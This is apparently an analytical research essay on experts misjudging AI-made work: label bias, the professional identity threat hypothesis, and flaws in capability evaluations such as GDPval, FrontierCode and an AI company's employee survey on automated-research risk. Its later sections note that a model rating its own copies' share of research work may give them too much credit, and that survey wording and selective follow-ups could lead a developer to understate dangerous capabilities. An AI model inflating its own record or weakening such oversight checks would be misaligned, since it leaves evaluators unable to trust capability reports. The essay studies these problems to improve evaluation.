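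The same people were much less accurate when they predicted AI companies' revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Following AI closely seems to help people predict test scores, perhaps because they can extend the trend in past scores. It helped less with predicting revenue, which depends on how the rest of the world responds to AI.

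Most predictions about jobs can't be checked yet. In surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers expected their own job to be automated later than most others. This fits the blogger Swizec's remark that people expect AI to replace somebody else. The researchers may have overestimated how special their work is, or they may be right, since people might go on improving AI systems until little other work is left to automate.

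### Virologists and beginners

A forecast about AI can also be wrong because the forecaster misjudges people. In 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of molecular biology tasks. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters to predict what share of each group would complete three core tasks. The table shows the median forecasts.

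| Forecasters | Without AI | With AI | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 |
| Measured result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The virologists, who know this work best, made the worst predictions. Parry and colleagues summarise the results as showing that AI was less useful than expected, which was true for every group. But the virologists' largest error was about the beginners without AI, whose success rate they put at more than four times the true figure. They expected about the same benefit from AI as the superforecasters did. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how hard it was to learn, which would make them overrate anybody's chances, with or without AI.

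With only 17 virologists, the difference in accuracy between them and the other forecasters could be due to chance. The trial's results are also imprecise. The percentages correspond to about five successes without AI and four with it, so AI may have helped a little or not at all. But it can't have helped as much as the virologists expected, because a 40% success rate would have meant about 31 successes.

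Biologists therefore underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a test in the first survey, but overestimated what beginners with AI would achieve in a laboratory in the second. The first survey's result may have raised the later forecasts, because by then it was clear that AI could do well on the test. The two questions are also very different, since an AI can give an expert's answer about a failed experiment even if its user lacks the skill to carry out the next one.

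## Is professional identity threat the cause?

Nobody has shown that identity threat causes professionals to misjudge AI work in their own field. Many doctors and other professionals feel that AI threatens their standing, and those who feel this most strongly are the most reluctant to let AI change how they work. But no published experiment appears to have raised or lowered this feeling among professionals and then measured how they rated AI work in their field. Ordinary readers, and even AI models, also rate work lower when they think an AI made it, so an AI label can lower ratings even when the judges have no profession to defend.

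### How people respond to threat

*Under Threat* (Petriglieri, 2011) defines an identity threat as an experience that a person takes as a sign of potential harm to the "value, meanings, or enactment" of an identity. Software that reads scans could harm a radiologist's identity in all three ways. Hospitals might value skill at reading scans less, the job might come to mean checking a machine's work, and radiologists might have fewer scans to read.

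In Petriglieri's theory, people may protect a threatened identity by disparaging the source of the threat, hiding the identity or persuading others of its worth. They may also change the identity by seeing the work differently, caring less about it or leaving the profession. Of these responses, disparagement would most directly lead a radiologist to rate an AI's report unfairly low.

Later research has identified more responses to identity threat. *Exploring the social identity threat response framework* analysed 84 people's accounts of threats. It found initial support for the theory, but also found that some people ignored the threat, sought help or responded constructively. *Under threat* (2021), a paper about occupational identity, argues that threatened workers seek more feedback. Professionals can therefore feel threatened by AI and still rate its work fairly, so evidence that they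 feel threatened isn't enough to show that the threat makes them misjudge it.

### Doctors and an AI called Sherlock

For *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl surveyed 164 medical students and 42 experienced physicians between 2017 and 2019. Participants read about Sherlock, a fictional system modelled on IBM's Watson that recommends treatments. They read that its recommendations had 90% agreement with the decisions of renowned panels of cancer specialists.

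Participants then said how far they agreed with statements about Sherlock. Some described threats to doctors' recognition, such as losing their status as experts. Others described threats to their capabilities, such as having less control over decisions about patients. A third set measured personal threat, with statements such as "Using Sherlock makes me feel less competent". The researchers measured resistance with statements such as "I do not want Sherlock to change the way I make clinical decisions".

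People who felt more threatened were more resistant. The correlation with resistance was 0.53 for threats to capabilities and 0.38 for threats to recognition, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. When the researchers included both in one statistical model, only threats to capabilities still predicted resistance. Personal threat also correlated with resistance, at 0.49, although the abstract mistakenly describes this link as negative.

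A one-time survey can't show that threat causes resistance, because someone who dislikes AI for another reason may agree with every worried statement about it. Some of the statements also overlap, since a doctor who fears losing control over clinical decisions won't want Sherlock to change how doctors make them.

Resisting a tool is also different from misjudging its output. Participants never saw a recommendation from Sherlock, so they had nothing to rate. A doctor could consider its advice excellent and still not want it in the consulting room. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a test manager who declined to try more advanced AI tools at work because she thought a mistake would have worse consequences for her than for her colleagues. She told the interviewers that "a tester is easier to fire than an architect". This worry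 about job security would apply however good the tools were.

Professionals who feel more threatened by AI might even rate it higher, because the better they think its advice is, the more reason they may have to worry about their own status.

In a more recent survey, *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026) asked 93 medical students and 65 clinicians in Germany how threatened they felt by AI and what benefits they expected from it. On average, participants expected AI to make diagnosis faster and more accurate. Those who felt more threatened had slightly lower expectations of such practical benefits, but the link could be due to chance (p = 0.11). A sample of this size can't rule out a modest link, but the survey gives little support to the idea that doctors dismiss AI as useless because they feel threatened.

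### Are specialists harsher than outsiders?

If threat makes professionals mark AI work down, the label effect should be larger among specialists than among outsiders, who have no position in the field to lose. It should also be larger among people who identify strongly with their profession, and on tasks they consider central to their work.

The best evidence that specialists judge AI more harshly comes from Gaube and colleagues' first chest X-ray experiment. Radiologists penalized AI advice more than other physicians did, but the difference could be chance. The penalty also disappeared in their follow-up, in which all the advice was correct. Identity threat doesn't easily explain this, because an AI that is always right should threaten a radiologist at least as much as one that makes mistakes.

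The other physicians were not true outsiders, so the public is a useful comparison for the radiologists. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports an experiment in which about 1,050 people without specialist knowledge rated medical advice. They rated it 0.28 standard deviations less reliable and 0.27 less empathic when it was labeled as coming from an AI instead of a human. The label did not affect how easy they found the advice to understand.

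The radiologists' penalty in 2021 was about 0.4 standard deviations. Taking away the public's reaction leaves very little:

Own-field penalty ≈ −0.40 − (−0.28) = −0.12

The uncertainty in this figure is about 0.14, so the true value could easily be zero. The comparison is crude, because the two experiments used different advice, questions and scales. But if members of the public penalise AI by 0.28 when judging advice about someone else's profession, at most a small part of the radiologists' 0.40 penalty needs to be explained by a threat to their own profession.

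Comparisons within a profession don't fit the theory well either. Surveys by Jussupow and colleagues and by Moldt and colleagues found that medical students felt more threatened by AI than experienced doctors did. Jussupow and colleagues suggest that experienced physicians believe they have skills that novices haven't yet developed and AI can't replace. If threat causes the label effect, the effect should be largest among the least experienced. But among the psychiatrists Maslej and colleagues tested, the AI label didn't affect residents more than it did senior doctors. The experiment was small, though, and residents may feel less threatened than students because they are already qualified doctors.

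### Professional identification and core tasks

Both X-ray experiments measured how strongly physicians identified with their profession, but neither tested whether stronger identification made the label effect larger. In the 2021 experiment, the radiologists' penalty remained after the researchers adjusted for identification and other individual differences. This is very weak evidence against identity threat because the researchers assigned the labels at random, so strongly identified radiologists were about equally likely to see either one. Adjusting for identification would hardly change the average penalty even if those radiologists were responsible for all of it.

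In the follow-up, physicians' professional identification did not predict their ratings of advice. Each additional point of identification was associated with a 0.03-point higher rating (standard error 0.05). But the researchers tested only whether strongly identified physicians rated advice higher or lower overall, while the identity threat theory concerns the gap between their ratings of AI and human advice.

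Suppose strongly identified radiologists rate a colleague's advice half a point higher than other radiologists do, and the AI's advice half a point lower. Their label effect is then one point larger, as the theory predicts. But if half of them see each label, the two differences cancel out, and identification appears to have no effect on ratings. To test the theory, the researchers would have to estimate the label effect separately for strongly and weakly identified physicians, which they have the data to do for both experiments.

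There is some evidence that people feel more threatened when AI takes over their core tasks. *Generative AI & Changing Work* (2025), a review of how workers adapt to AI, found that some workers felt their role was devalued when they handed over tasks they considered central to their professional identity. Others redefined their role and saw AI as a chance to grow. The review covers how people felt about their jobs and doesn't show that anyone rated AI work unfairly.

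The experiment with psychiatrists is a rough test of the theory. Choosing a treatment is presumably closer to the core of a psychiatrist's identity than summarising notes, which many doctors would gladly give up. The penalty was slightly larger for correct treatment recommendations than for summaries, as the theory predicts, but it was smallest for incorrect recommendations. The experiment wasn't designed for this comparison, and a better test would ask psychiatrists beforehand which tasks they would hate to lose.

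### Readers with no career to protect

Ordinary readers also mark down work labelled as AI-generated, even in fields where they have no career. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes sixteen experiments by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Robert Seamans, with 27,491 participants. Participants read a poem or story and rated it on measures such as creativity and enjoyment. The researchers told some of them that an AI had written it and others that a person had. Ratings were generally lower under the AI label, though not on every measure in every experiment.

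To try to reduce the penalty, the researchers varied the subject and style, asked some participants to judge the writing by objective standards instead of as art, had some read articles about AI's impressive abilities, and gave the AI a name and a gender. None of these changes reliably reduced it. Prize-winning stories by human authors also scored lower when readers thought an AI had written them, and the drop was just as large when the label credited a person who had used AI.

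In two of these experiments, with about 900 people each, Raj and colleagues also measured identity threat. It did not seem to explain why the AI label lowered ratings, but perceived authenticity did. People found the AI-labelled writing less authentic, and the penalty disappeared once the researchers controlled for this. That doesn't prove that a lack of authenticity caused the lower ratings, because readers who dislike a story for any reason may also call it inauthentic. The participants were also members of the public, so identity threat could still affect novelists.

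Not every study of lay people finds a penalty. The small experiment by Todasco and Cesare found no clear overall penalty for short fiction, but people with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend a story when it had the human label. People with a high opinion of AI showed no such preference. In a larger experiment, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments changed people's minds about equally whether they were credited to an AI, a human expert or nobody. However, this experiment measured persuasion, which is different from rating a text highly. Doctors likewise followed AI-labelled advice that they had rated lower.

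A defender of identity threat could reply that lay people also have an identity to protect, as humans. *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* suggests that AI art challenges people's belief that humans are special, and that they may defend this belief by rating the art lower. In the experiments described in PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*, the bias was stronger among people who saw creativity as uniquely human.

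This reply may be right about art, but it replaces a threat to professional identity with a threat to human uniqueness. That threat would affect everybody, so it can't explain why specialists would be harsher than outsiders. A simpler explanation for the finding is that people who believe only humans are creative will expect AI art to be uncreative, and may rate it accordingly without feeling threatened.

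### AI models that prefer human authors

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) found a larger bias in AI judges, which have no profession. The researchers used *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They chose 30 of the versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. Judges saw both versions and picked the one that better matched the style. Some judges saw no authors' names, some saw the correct names, and some saw the names swapped. The table shows how often they picked GPT-4's version.

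| Judges | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

The last column is the difference between reversed and true labels. Both people and AI models were more likely to pick GPT-4's text when it was labeled as Queneau's, and the shift was two and a half times as large among the models. Queneau is a famous author, so some of the people may have responded to his reputation. The models behaved much the same when the labels read only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but the researchers did not repeat this test with people.

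AI models don't always show the larger bias. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), source labels biased people more than they biased language models when judging whether arguments contained logical fallacies. The human participants were very familiar with AI, but the labels still biased them.

The models' preference shows that a judge can have a strong label effect without a career or reputation to defend, but it doesn't show that people are biased for the same reason. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned the preference from human writing and the human feedback used in training. If so, people had the bias first, and some may have had it because they felt threatened.

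### When the label is fair evidence

A rater may also mark AI-labelled work down because the label is useful information. Raters can rarely measure quality exactly. They form an impression, which may be wrong, and they often know how good similar work has been in the past. A sensible rater combines the two:

Rating = w × impression + (1 − w) × expectation

w = V / (V + N)

The expectation is the average quality of work with the same label. V is the variance of true quality among such works, meaning how widely they differ in quality, and N is the variance of the errors in the rater's impressions. A careful check makes N small, so w is close to 1 and the rating depends almost entirely on the work itself. If quality is hard to judge, N is large and the expectation counts for more. When quality and errors both follow a bell curve, no other way of combining the expectation with the rater's impression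 gives a smaller average squared error.

Take the tax lawyers in the first section's invented example. Suppose they have learned from experience that colleagues' memos deserve a 7 out of 10 on average and AI memos a 5. Let V and N both be 1, so that w is 0.5. A lawyer reads a memo that seems to deserve a 7:

Labelled "human": 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 7 = 7

Labelled "AI": 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 5 = 6

The lawyer is right to take off a point because of the AI label. Some of the AI memos that look like a 7 are 6s that look better than they are, and others are 8s that look worse. Since the average AI memo deserves a 5, there are many more 6s than 8s, so the memos that look like a 7 deserve a 6 on average.

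The label effect in this account is:

Label effect = (1 − w) × (expectation for AI work − expectation for human work)

For the lawyers, this is 0.5 × (5 − 7) = −1.0. Suppose the engineers find tax memos much harder to judge, so N is 4 and w is 0.2. They have also heard little about AI's performance in tax law and expect its memos to be only half a point worse. Their label effect is 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4. The own-field penalty is then −0.6, the same as in the original table, even though nobody feels threatened and everyone makes the best use of the information they have.

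An own-field penalty is therefore not enough to establish identity threat, even in a large and careful experiment, because specialists may know more about AI's record in their field. Under this explanation, specialists aren't always harsher, since they are also better at judging the work and so rely less on the label. If the lawyers checked the memo more thoroughly and reduced N to 0.25, w would rise to 0.8 and their penalty would fall from 1.0 to 0.4.

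Several findings fit this account. The psychiatrists' penalty was smaller for accuracy and completeness, which they could check against the notes. The programmers who penalised AI use most had never adopted it, and they may have expected less of it. In *Will people embrace AI art?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 60 students rated paintings credited to human artists, to ordinary AI or to "SuperPainter", an AI that had supposedly cost 500 million yuan and needed 30 to 40 minutes for each picture. AI had made all the paintings. The students rated the SuperPainter pictures as more creative, refined and aesthetically valuable than those credited to ordinary AI, though still below those credited to humans. The researchers attribute this to the effort people imagine went into a picture, but a reasonable person would also expect an expensive system to paint better.

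The account justifies the penalty only if the rater's expectation is accurate. People whose opinion of AI is based on the systems of 2023 will mark current work down too far, even if they don't feel threatened. An expectation can also be wrong for the work in question. Without labels, the people in Haverals and Martin's experiment picked GPT-4's versions slightly more often than Queneau's, so those who expected the AI to match the styles less well were mistaken. The account also doesn't easily explain why readers enjoy a story less when it is labeled as AI-written, since they don't need the author's record to know how much they enjoyed it.

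Both accounts could be true. A threatened professional may remember AI's failures more easily than its successes and so expect too little of it. The formula would then describe the rating correctly, and threat would explain why the expectation in the formula was too low.

### Experiments that come close

Only an experiment that changes how threatened people feel can separate threat from the traits and opinions that go with it. The closest to this is another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which 120 students who were not studying art compared 40 pairs of paintings. In each pair, one painting was credited to a company's artists and the other to AI. Half the students read that the company might buy the AI to help its artists, and the other half read that it might replace artists with the AI if the AI performed well.

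Students in the replacement group picked the AI-labelled painting less often than the other group on all four questions, which were about creativity, beauty, refinement and personal preference. The differences ranged from about half a standard deviation for beauty to 1.26 standard deviations for preference. Both groups picked the human-labelled painting more often overall.

This is evidence that a threatening story can increase bias against AI, but the students' own profession was not under threat. They had also just read that a good result for the AI could cost artists their jobs, so some may have chosen the human paintings to save those jobs while privately thinking the AI's picture was better. The study had no neutral group. The comparison group read that AI would make the artists' work easier, which may have made those students more generous to AI than usual.

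In the same paper, 102 students rated possible uses for new materials, such as preserving flowers in transparent resin. Their ratings of novelty and usefulness did not differ significantly between ideas labelled as AI's and those labelled as other people's. Bias against AI art may therefore be a poor guide to how engineers or doctors treat AI work, which involves more checkable facts.

Other experiments either do not vary threat or do not measure how people rate an AI's work. In *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues (2025) gave physicians descriptions of a clinical AI system that differed in features such as how well it explained itself, and measured how threatened the physicians felt as a result. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) reports two experiments comparing AI help offered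 unasked with AI help that people requested. Participants said how much the AI made them question their competence and whether they would accept its help, but they did not rate any work it had done.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

A decisive experiment would randomly vary both the threat and the label. Radiologists could begin by reading one of two short articles about an AI system that reads scans. One would say that hospitals plan to use it to reduce radiologists' role and status, and the other that hospitals plan to keep their role as it is. Both would need to give the same accuracy figures, because an article about AI replacing radiologists would otherwise suggest that AI is very good, which could raise ratings while the threat lowered them. A third group would read about something unrelated, to show which article had changed the ratings.

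The radiologists would then rate identical reports, some with planted errors, under randomly assigned AI and human labels. The researchers would tell them that the ratings would not affect anyone's job. They would also need to check that the first article had worked. The supplement to *When "Who I Am" Is Under Threat* describes suitable questions, which researchers have already tried on teachers' professional identity. Before seeing any reports, participants would say how good they expected the AI's to be.

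The main result would be the change in the label effect:

Effect of threat = label effect with the threatening article − label effect with the reassuring article

A clearly negative number would show that threat makes radiologists harsher on AI work. To find out whether this happens only in their own field, the researchers would run the same experiment with physicians who don't read scans for a living. They could also have the radiologists rate less central work, such as appointment letters.

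Nobody seems to have done this, perhaps partly because it would take so many radiologists. If each radiologist saw only one label, reliably detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations would take about 800 radiologists, 200 for each of the four combinations of article and label. An effect of that size would be as large as the whole penalty in the 2021 experiment, which had 138 radiologists. Showing each radiologist both labels on different reports would reduce the number considerably, but it would also make the purpose of the study easier to guess.

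If the threatening article increased the penalty while expectations of the AI stayed the same, threat would be affecting the ratings directly. If expectations also fell, threat might be lowering the ratings by lowering expectations. If the article made radiologists feel threatened but left the penalty unchanged, the cause would more likely be their opinion of AI's record or a general dislike of machine-made work, both of which people outside radiology may share.

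## What does this mean for capability evaluations that rely on experts?

Capability evaluations can keep relying on experts, but evaluators need to measure the experts' errors as well as the AI's performance. Professionals have both overrated and underrated AI, so no standard correction will work. The most likely error depends on what evaluators ask the experts to do. In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare unlabelled pieces of finished work, and they may reward polish or recognise the AI's style. In FrontierCode, a programming benchmark from the AI company Cognition, software maintainers write the standard in advance and may demand more than they would of a colleague. AI companies also survey their own staff about what a model can do, and those employees know which model they are judging.

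### Professionals comparing finished work

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested AI on work from 44 occupations, including accounting, law and software development. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned real work into 1,320 tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value AI produces per unit of energy, gives the example of an accounting task about a music tour's profits and losses.

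For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a human expert's. They saw the request, the source files and the unlabelled results, and gave detailed reasons for their choice. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each AI model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. Much stronger models have come out since, so this score is a poor guide to what AI can do now. The score also makes the model look closer to parity than it was, because ties count as successes for the AI. If a tenth of comparisons were ties, an AI as good as the professionals would win 45% and tie 10%, for a score of 55%.

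Two graders of the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. Graders who tossed coins would agree 50% of the time. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, but chance agreement is also highest for those models. Two graders who each picked the human's work 80% of the time at random would agree on 68% of comparisons. The graders therefore seem to have only loosely shared a standard. Averaging over many graders and tasks removes most of the resulting noise, but not an error that most graders share.

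One such error could come from graders recognising the AI's work. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style and content unchanged, and they acknowledge that graders may have inferred the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. The paper's main text doesn't report how often graders recognised AI work.

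A modest bias could have changed the result. Suppose again that a tenth of comparisons were ties, that Claude's work was as good as the professionals', and that graders recognised it half the time. Its score would have fallen from 55% to 47.6% if graders had unfairly judged it worse in about 15% of the comparisons in which they recognised it. There is no evidence that they did, but the published figures don't rule it out.

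Hiding stylistic signs of AI would have created another problem, because formatting is part of the work, and a client would object to black squares in a file whoever made it. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files carefully, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. That gain may have come from both better work and files that looked less obviously AI-made.

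Graders can also be too generous. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first and was especially good at formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Graders can catch many wrong figures in an hour, but nobody used the spreadsheets or acted on the advice. The AI research ideas that Si and colleagues tested also impressed specialists until other researchers carried them out.

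### Maintainers who write the rules

FrontierCode measures whether a project's maintainers would accept an AI's code, but the maintainers don't review each change. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain that more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, turning their standards into a list of criteria. Automated tests then check that the program works, other checks limit how many files and lines the AI may change, and a language model scores qualities that tests can't measure, such as readability. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, largely keeps this method but adds larger tasks and stricter criteria.

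Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that failed even one of them. Such a change scores zero. In one task, the AI had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user would see the same text, but the change failed a blocker because the later lines would go to the wrong place if somebody redirected the function.

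Fixing the criteria beforehand prevents a maintainer from marking down a particular change because an AI made it, but a maintainer who distrusts AI could still write criteria that few colleagues would meet. The task writers did test for another kind of unfairness. They tried to write a valid solution unlike the reference solution, and treated the criteria as too rigid if that solution failed. They also tried to get a passing score with deliberately bad code. These checks make the criteria more accurate, but they don't show whether maintainers hold people to the same standard as AI.

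A human baseline would show how often expert reviewers reject human work that had previously been accepted. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged. Cognition could score the originally merged changes against its own criteria, but Lu and colleagues report no human scores. Some of those changes would probably fail. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the merged change, and Cognition says its reviews often found subtle cases that the original code had missed. In one project, an AI agent found a security flaw in the merged code.

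Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at launch, with 45.5%. Its gap with the merged human changes would be wide if they scored 95% on the same criteria, but small if they scored 50%. The score is also not an acceptance rate, because a change that clears every blocker can still lose points on lesser criteria. At least 45.5% of the model's attempts must therefore have passed, and probably more.

The results are more useful for comparing AI systems with each other. On the previous version of the benchmark, Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 44.2%. On version 2.0, Kimi K3 scored 17.7%. Both versions tested the same models, so the wider gap comes from version 2.0's harder tasks and stricter standards.

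### Asking an AI company's own staff

In early 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research well enough to be dangerous. The model did too well on most of the company's existing tests for those tests to rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk.

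The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the chance at 40% and employees who put it at 0.1% would have chosen the same answer, and surveying more people wouldn't have distinguished between them.

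The survey's wording may also have led employees to understate what the model could do, a concern METR raised. Anthropic told employees in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a risk threshold, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their own work, because the programmers in its 2025 trial had misjudged this badly.

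Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model discloses that five of the 16 employees initially gave an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. However, one of them never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic strongly pressured them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

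If a company follows up only with employees whose answers suggest danger, the conversations can lower its estimate of the risk but never raise it. Employees who chose the lowest answer may also have misunderstood the question. Anthropic could have avoided this imbalance by following up with a random selection of employees, or with all 16.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. A survey's conclusion can therefore be right even when the survey is poor evidence for it.

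Anthropic has since published other kinds of evidence. Its August 2026 report, which the blogger thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*, includes scores on a test of how well models can substitute for its researchers. Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and a model Anthropic had not released scored 62.8%. Outsiders can examine a scored test more easily than an employee's impression, but the score is informative only if the test resembles the researchers' real work.

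In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* took a third approach and estimated the share of the company's research that AI was already doing. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

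By this estimate, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from general instructions while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

Work records are better evidence than employees' predictions, because they show what happened. But an AI developer's own model produced the ratings, and it may give other copies of itself too much credit. The estimate also measures use rather than ability. If researchers don't trust Claude with a task it could do, the task counts as human work and the estimate understates Claude's ability. To check the ratings, people outside the company could rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators access to internal data and have them monitor measurements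 like these.

### Why the direction of the error matters

If experts overrate an AI system, a hospital or law firm may rely on it too soon, for example by letting it read scans unsupervised. If they underrate a dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a weapon, the developer may release the system without suitable protection. Telling experts to mark strictly reduces the first risk but increases the second.

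Professional standards can be especially misleading when evaluators are judging how dangerous a model is. A maintainer has good reasons to reject working code that ignores the project's conventions, and FrontierCode gives some code of this kind a score of zero. But the same code could still be useful to a criminal, who only needs it to work. Evaluations of misuse should therefore count working solutions separately from those that also meet professional standards.

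How to handle uncertainty in expert estimates also depends on the decision. Suppose experts think an AI could complete between 20% and 60% of the steps in a research project. Someone deciding whether to rely on the AI should plan for 20%, while someone deciding whether to guard against misuse should plan for 60%. Reporting only the midpoint, 40%, would make both less careful than they should be.

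Even unprejudiced experts can underrate a system that has recently improved, because they reasonably judge new work partly by how good AI work has been in the past. Suppose that AI work used to deserve 5 out of 10 and a new system's work deserves 7. If experts who know the source give equal weight to what they see and what they expect, their ratings will average

0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 5 = 6

and the evaluation will miss half of the improvement. In an evaluation, relying on past experience is circular, because people need the result in order to update their expectations. This is a reason to hide the source from experts even if none of them has anything against AI.

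### A procedure for evaluators

The following steps would reveal most of the errors described so far. Each has a cost, and few evaluators could afford them all.

1. Hide the source. Remove names, file details and other direct clues. Standardising the style as well makes the AI harder to recognise, but then experts no longer judge what a client would receive. People who often use AI for writing may recognise it anyway.

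2. Mix in human work as a baseline, and don't tell the experts how much there is. Good human work is expensive, since a hundred seven-hour tasks would take 700 hours. The comparison also depends on who does the work and under what conditions, as the law professors' three-minute answers showed.

3. On a separate set of items, assign "AI" and "human" labels at random, so that some are false. This is the only step that directly measures the label effect. The evaluators should tell the experts afterwards which labels were false and why. Experts who learn this will doubt the next labels they see, so an evaluator with a small pool of specialists can't do it often. Using only true labels would avoid the deception but couldn't measure the label effect.

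4. After the ratings, ask the experts to guess who made each unlabelled item. The useful result is how much more often they suspect the AI work than the human work. As with the advice columns, the guesses can't show whether suspicion lowered a rating. If the question follows every item, experts will start looking for signs of AI in the next one. If it comes at the end, they may have forgotten some of the items.

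5. Require named errors. Experts should mark where each fault is, what is wrong and how serious it is, and a colleague who doesn't know the source should try to confirm it. This takes more time and works better for a wrong dose than for a dull argument. Experts may also search harder for faults in work that they suspect came from AI.

6. Include people from outside the specialty in the experiment with random labels, to estimate the own-field penalty. They should otherwise resemble the specialists, and their ratings shouldn't count towards the AI's score, because they may miss serious faults. An evaluator who only wants to correct the specialists' ratings can skip this step, since the correction is the same whatever caused the bias.

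7. Check a sample against outcomes by running the code, redoing the calculation or waiting for the confirmed diagnosis. The sample should include work that experts praised as well as work they rejected, because rechecking only the AI's apparent mistakes, as in TheoPhysEval, can't lower its score. Some outcomes take years, and some work, such as an essay, has no outcome that would settle its quality.

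With a small budget, the best choices are probably to hide the source of each piece of work, include human work and check some outcomes. Only checking outcomes can catch a mistake shared by all the experts, such as a fault that nobody noticed. Asking experts to guess which work is AI-generated costs very little and helps to decide whether the experiment with random labels is worth running, because a bias hardly matters if experts suspect human work of being AI-generated as often as they suspect AI work.

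### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an AI writes audit memos as well as accountants do. To measure the label effect, eight accountants each rate ten memos from 1 to 10. Some memos are by AI and some by people. For each accountant, the evaluator picks five memos at random to label "AI" and labels the other five "human", whoever really wrote them. These invented numbers are the accountants' average ratings:

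| Accountant | Labelled "AI" | Labelled "human" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 6.8 | −0.8 |
| B | 5.6 | 5.8 | −0.2 |
| C | 7.2 | 7.0 | +0.2 |
| D | 4.8 | 6.0 | −1.2 |
| E | 6.4 | 6.8 | −0.4 |
| F | 6.6 | 7.2 | −0.6 |
| G | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| H | 6.0 | 7.0 | −1.0 |

The differences add up to −4.0, so the label effect is −4.0 / 8 = −0.5. They have a standard deviation of 0.49, which gives

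Standard error = 0.49 / √8 ≈ 0.17

With only eight people, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.4 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual 2, and runs from −0.91 to −0.09. The label probably lowers ratings, but the effect could be nearly a full point or almost nothing.

Now suppose that a larger panel of accountants has rated a new set of memos under their true labels. The human memos averaged 6.9 and the AI memos 6.6, so the human memos lead by 0.3. Removing the label effect reverses the result:

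Corrected AI lead = (6.6 − 6.9) − (−0.5) = +0.2

But the label effect is uncertain, so the corrected figure could be anywhere from −0.21 to +0.61. Uncertainty in the panel's averages widens that range further. The label effect is therefore large enough to reverse the comparison, but the evaluator can't tell whether it did. Tripling the number of accountants in the label experiment to 24 would narrow its margin of error from about 0.4 to about 0.2.

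The conclusion is different if the panel gave the same averages without seeing any labels. Suppose the accountants suspected AI in 60% of the AI memos and 35% of the human ones. If suspicion lowers a rating as much as a label does, the distortion is

−0.5 × (0.60 − 0.35) ≈ −0.13

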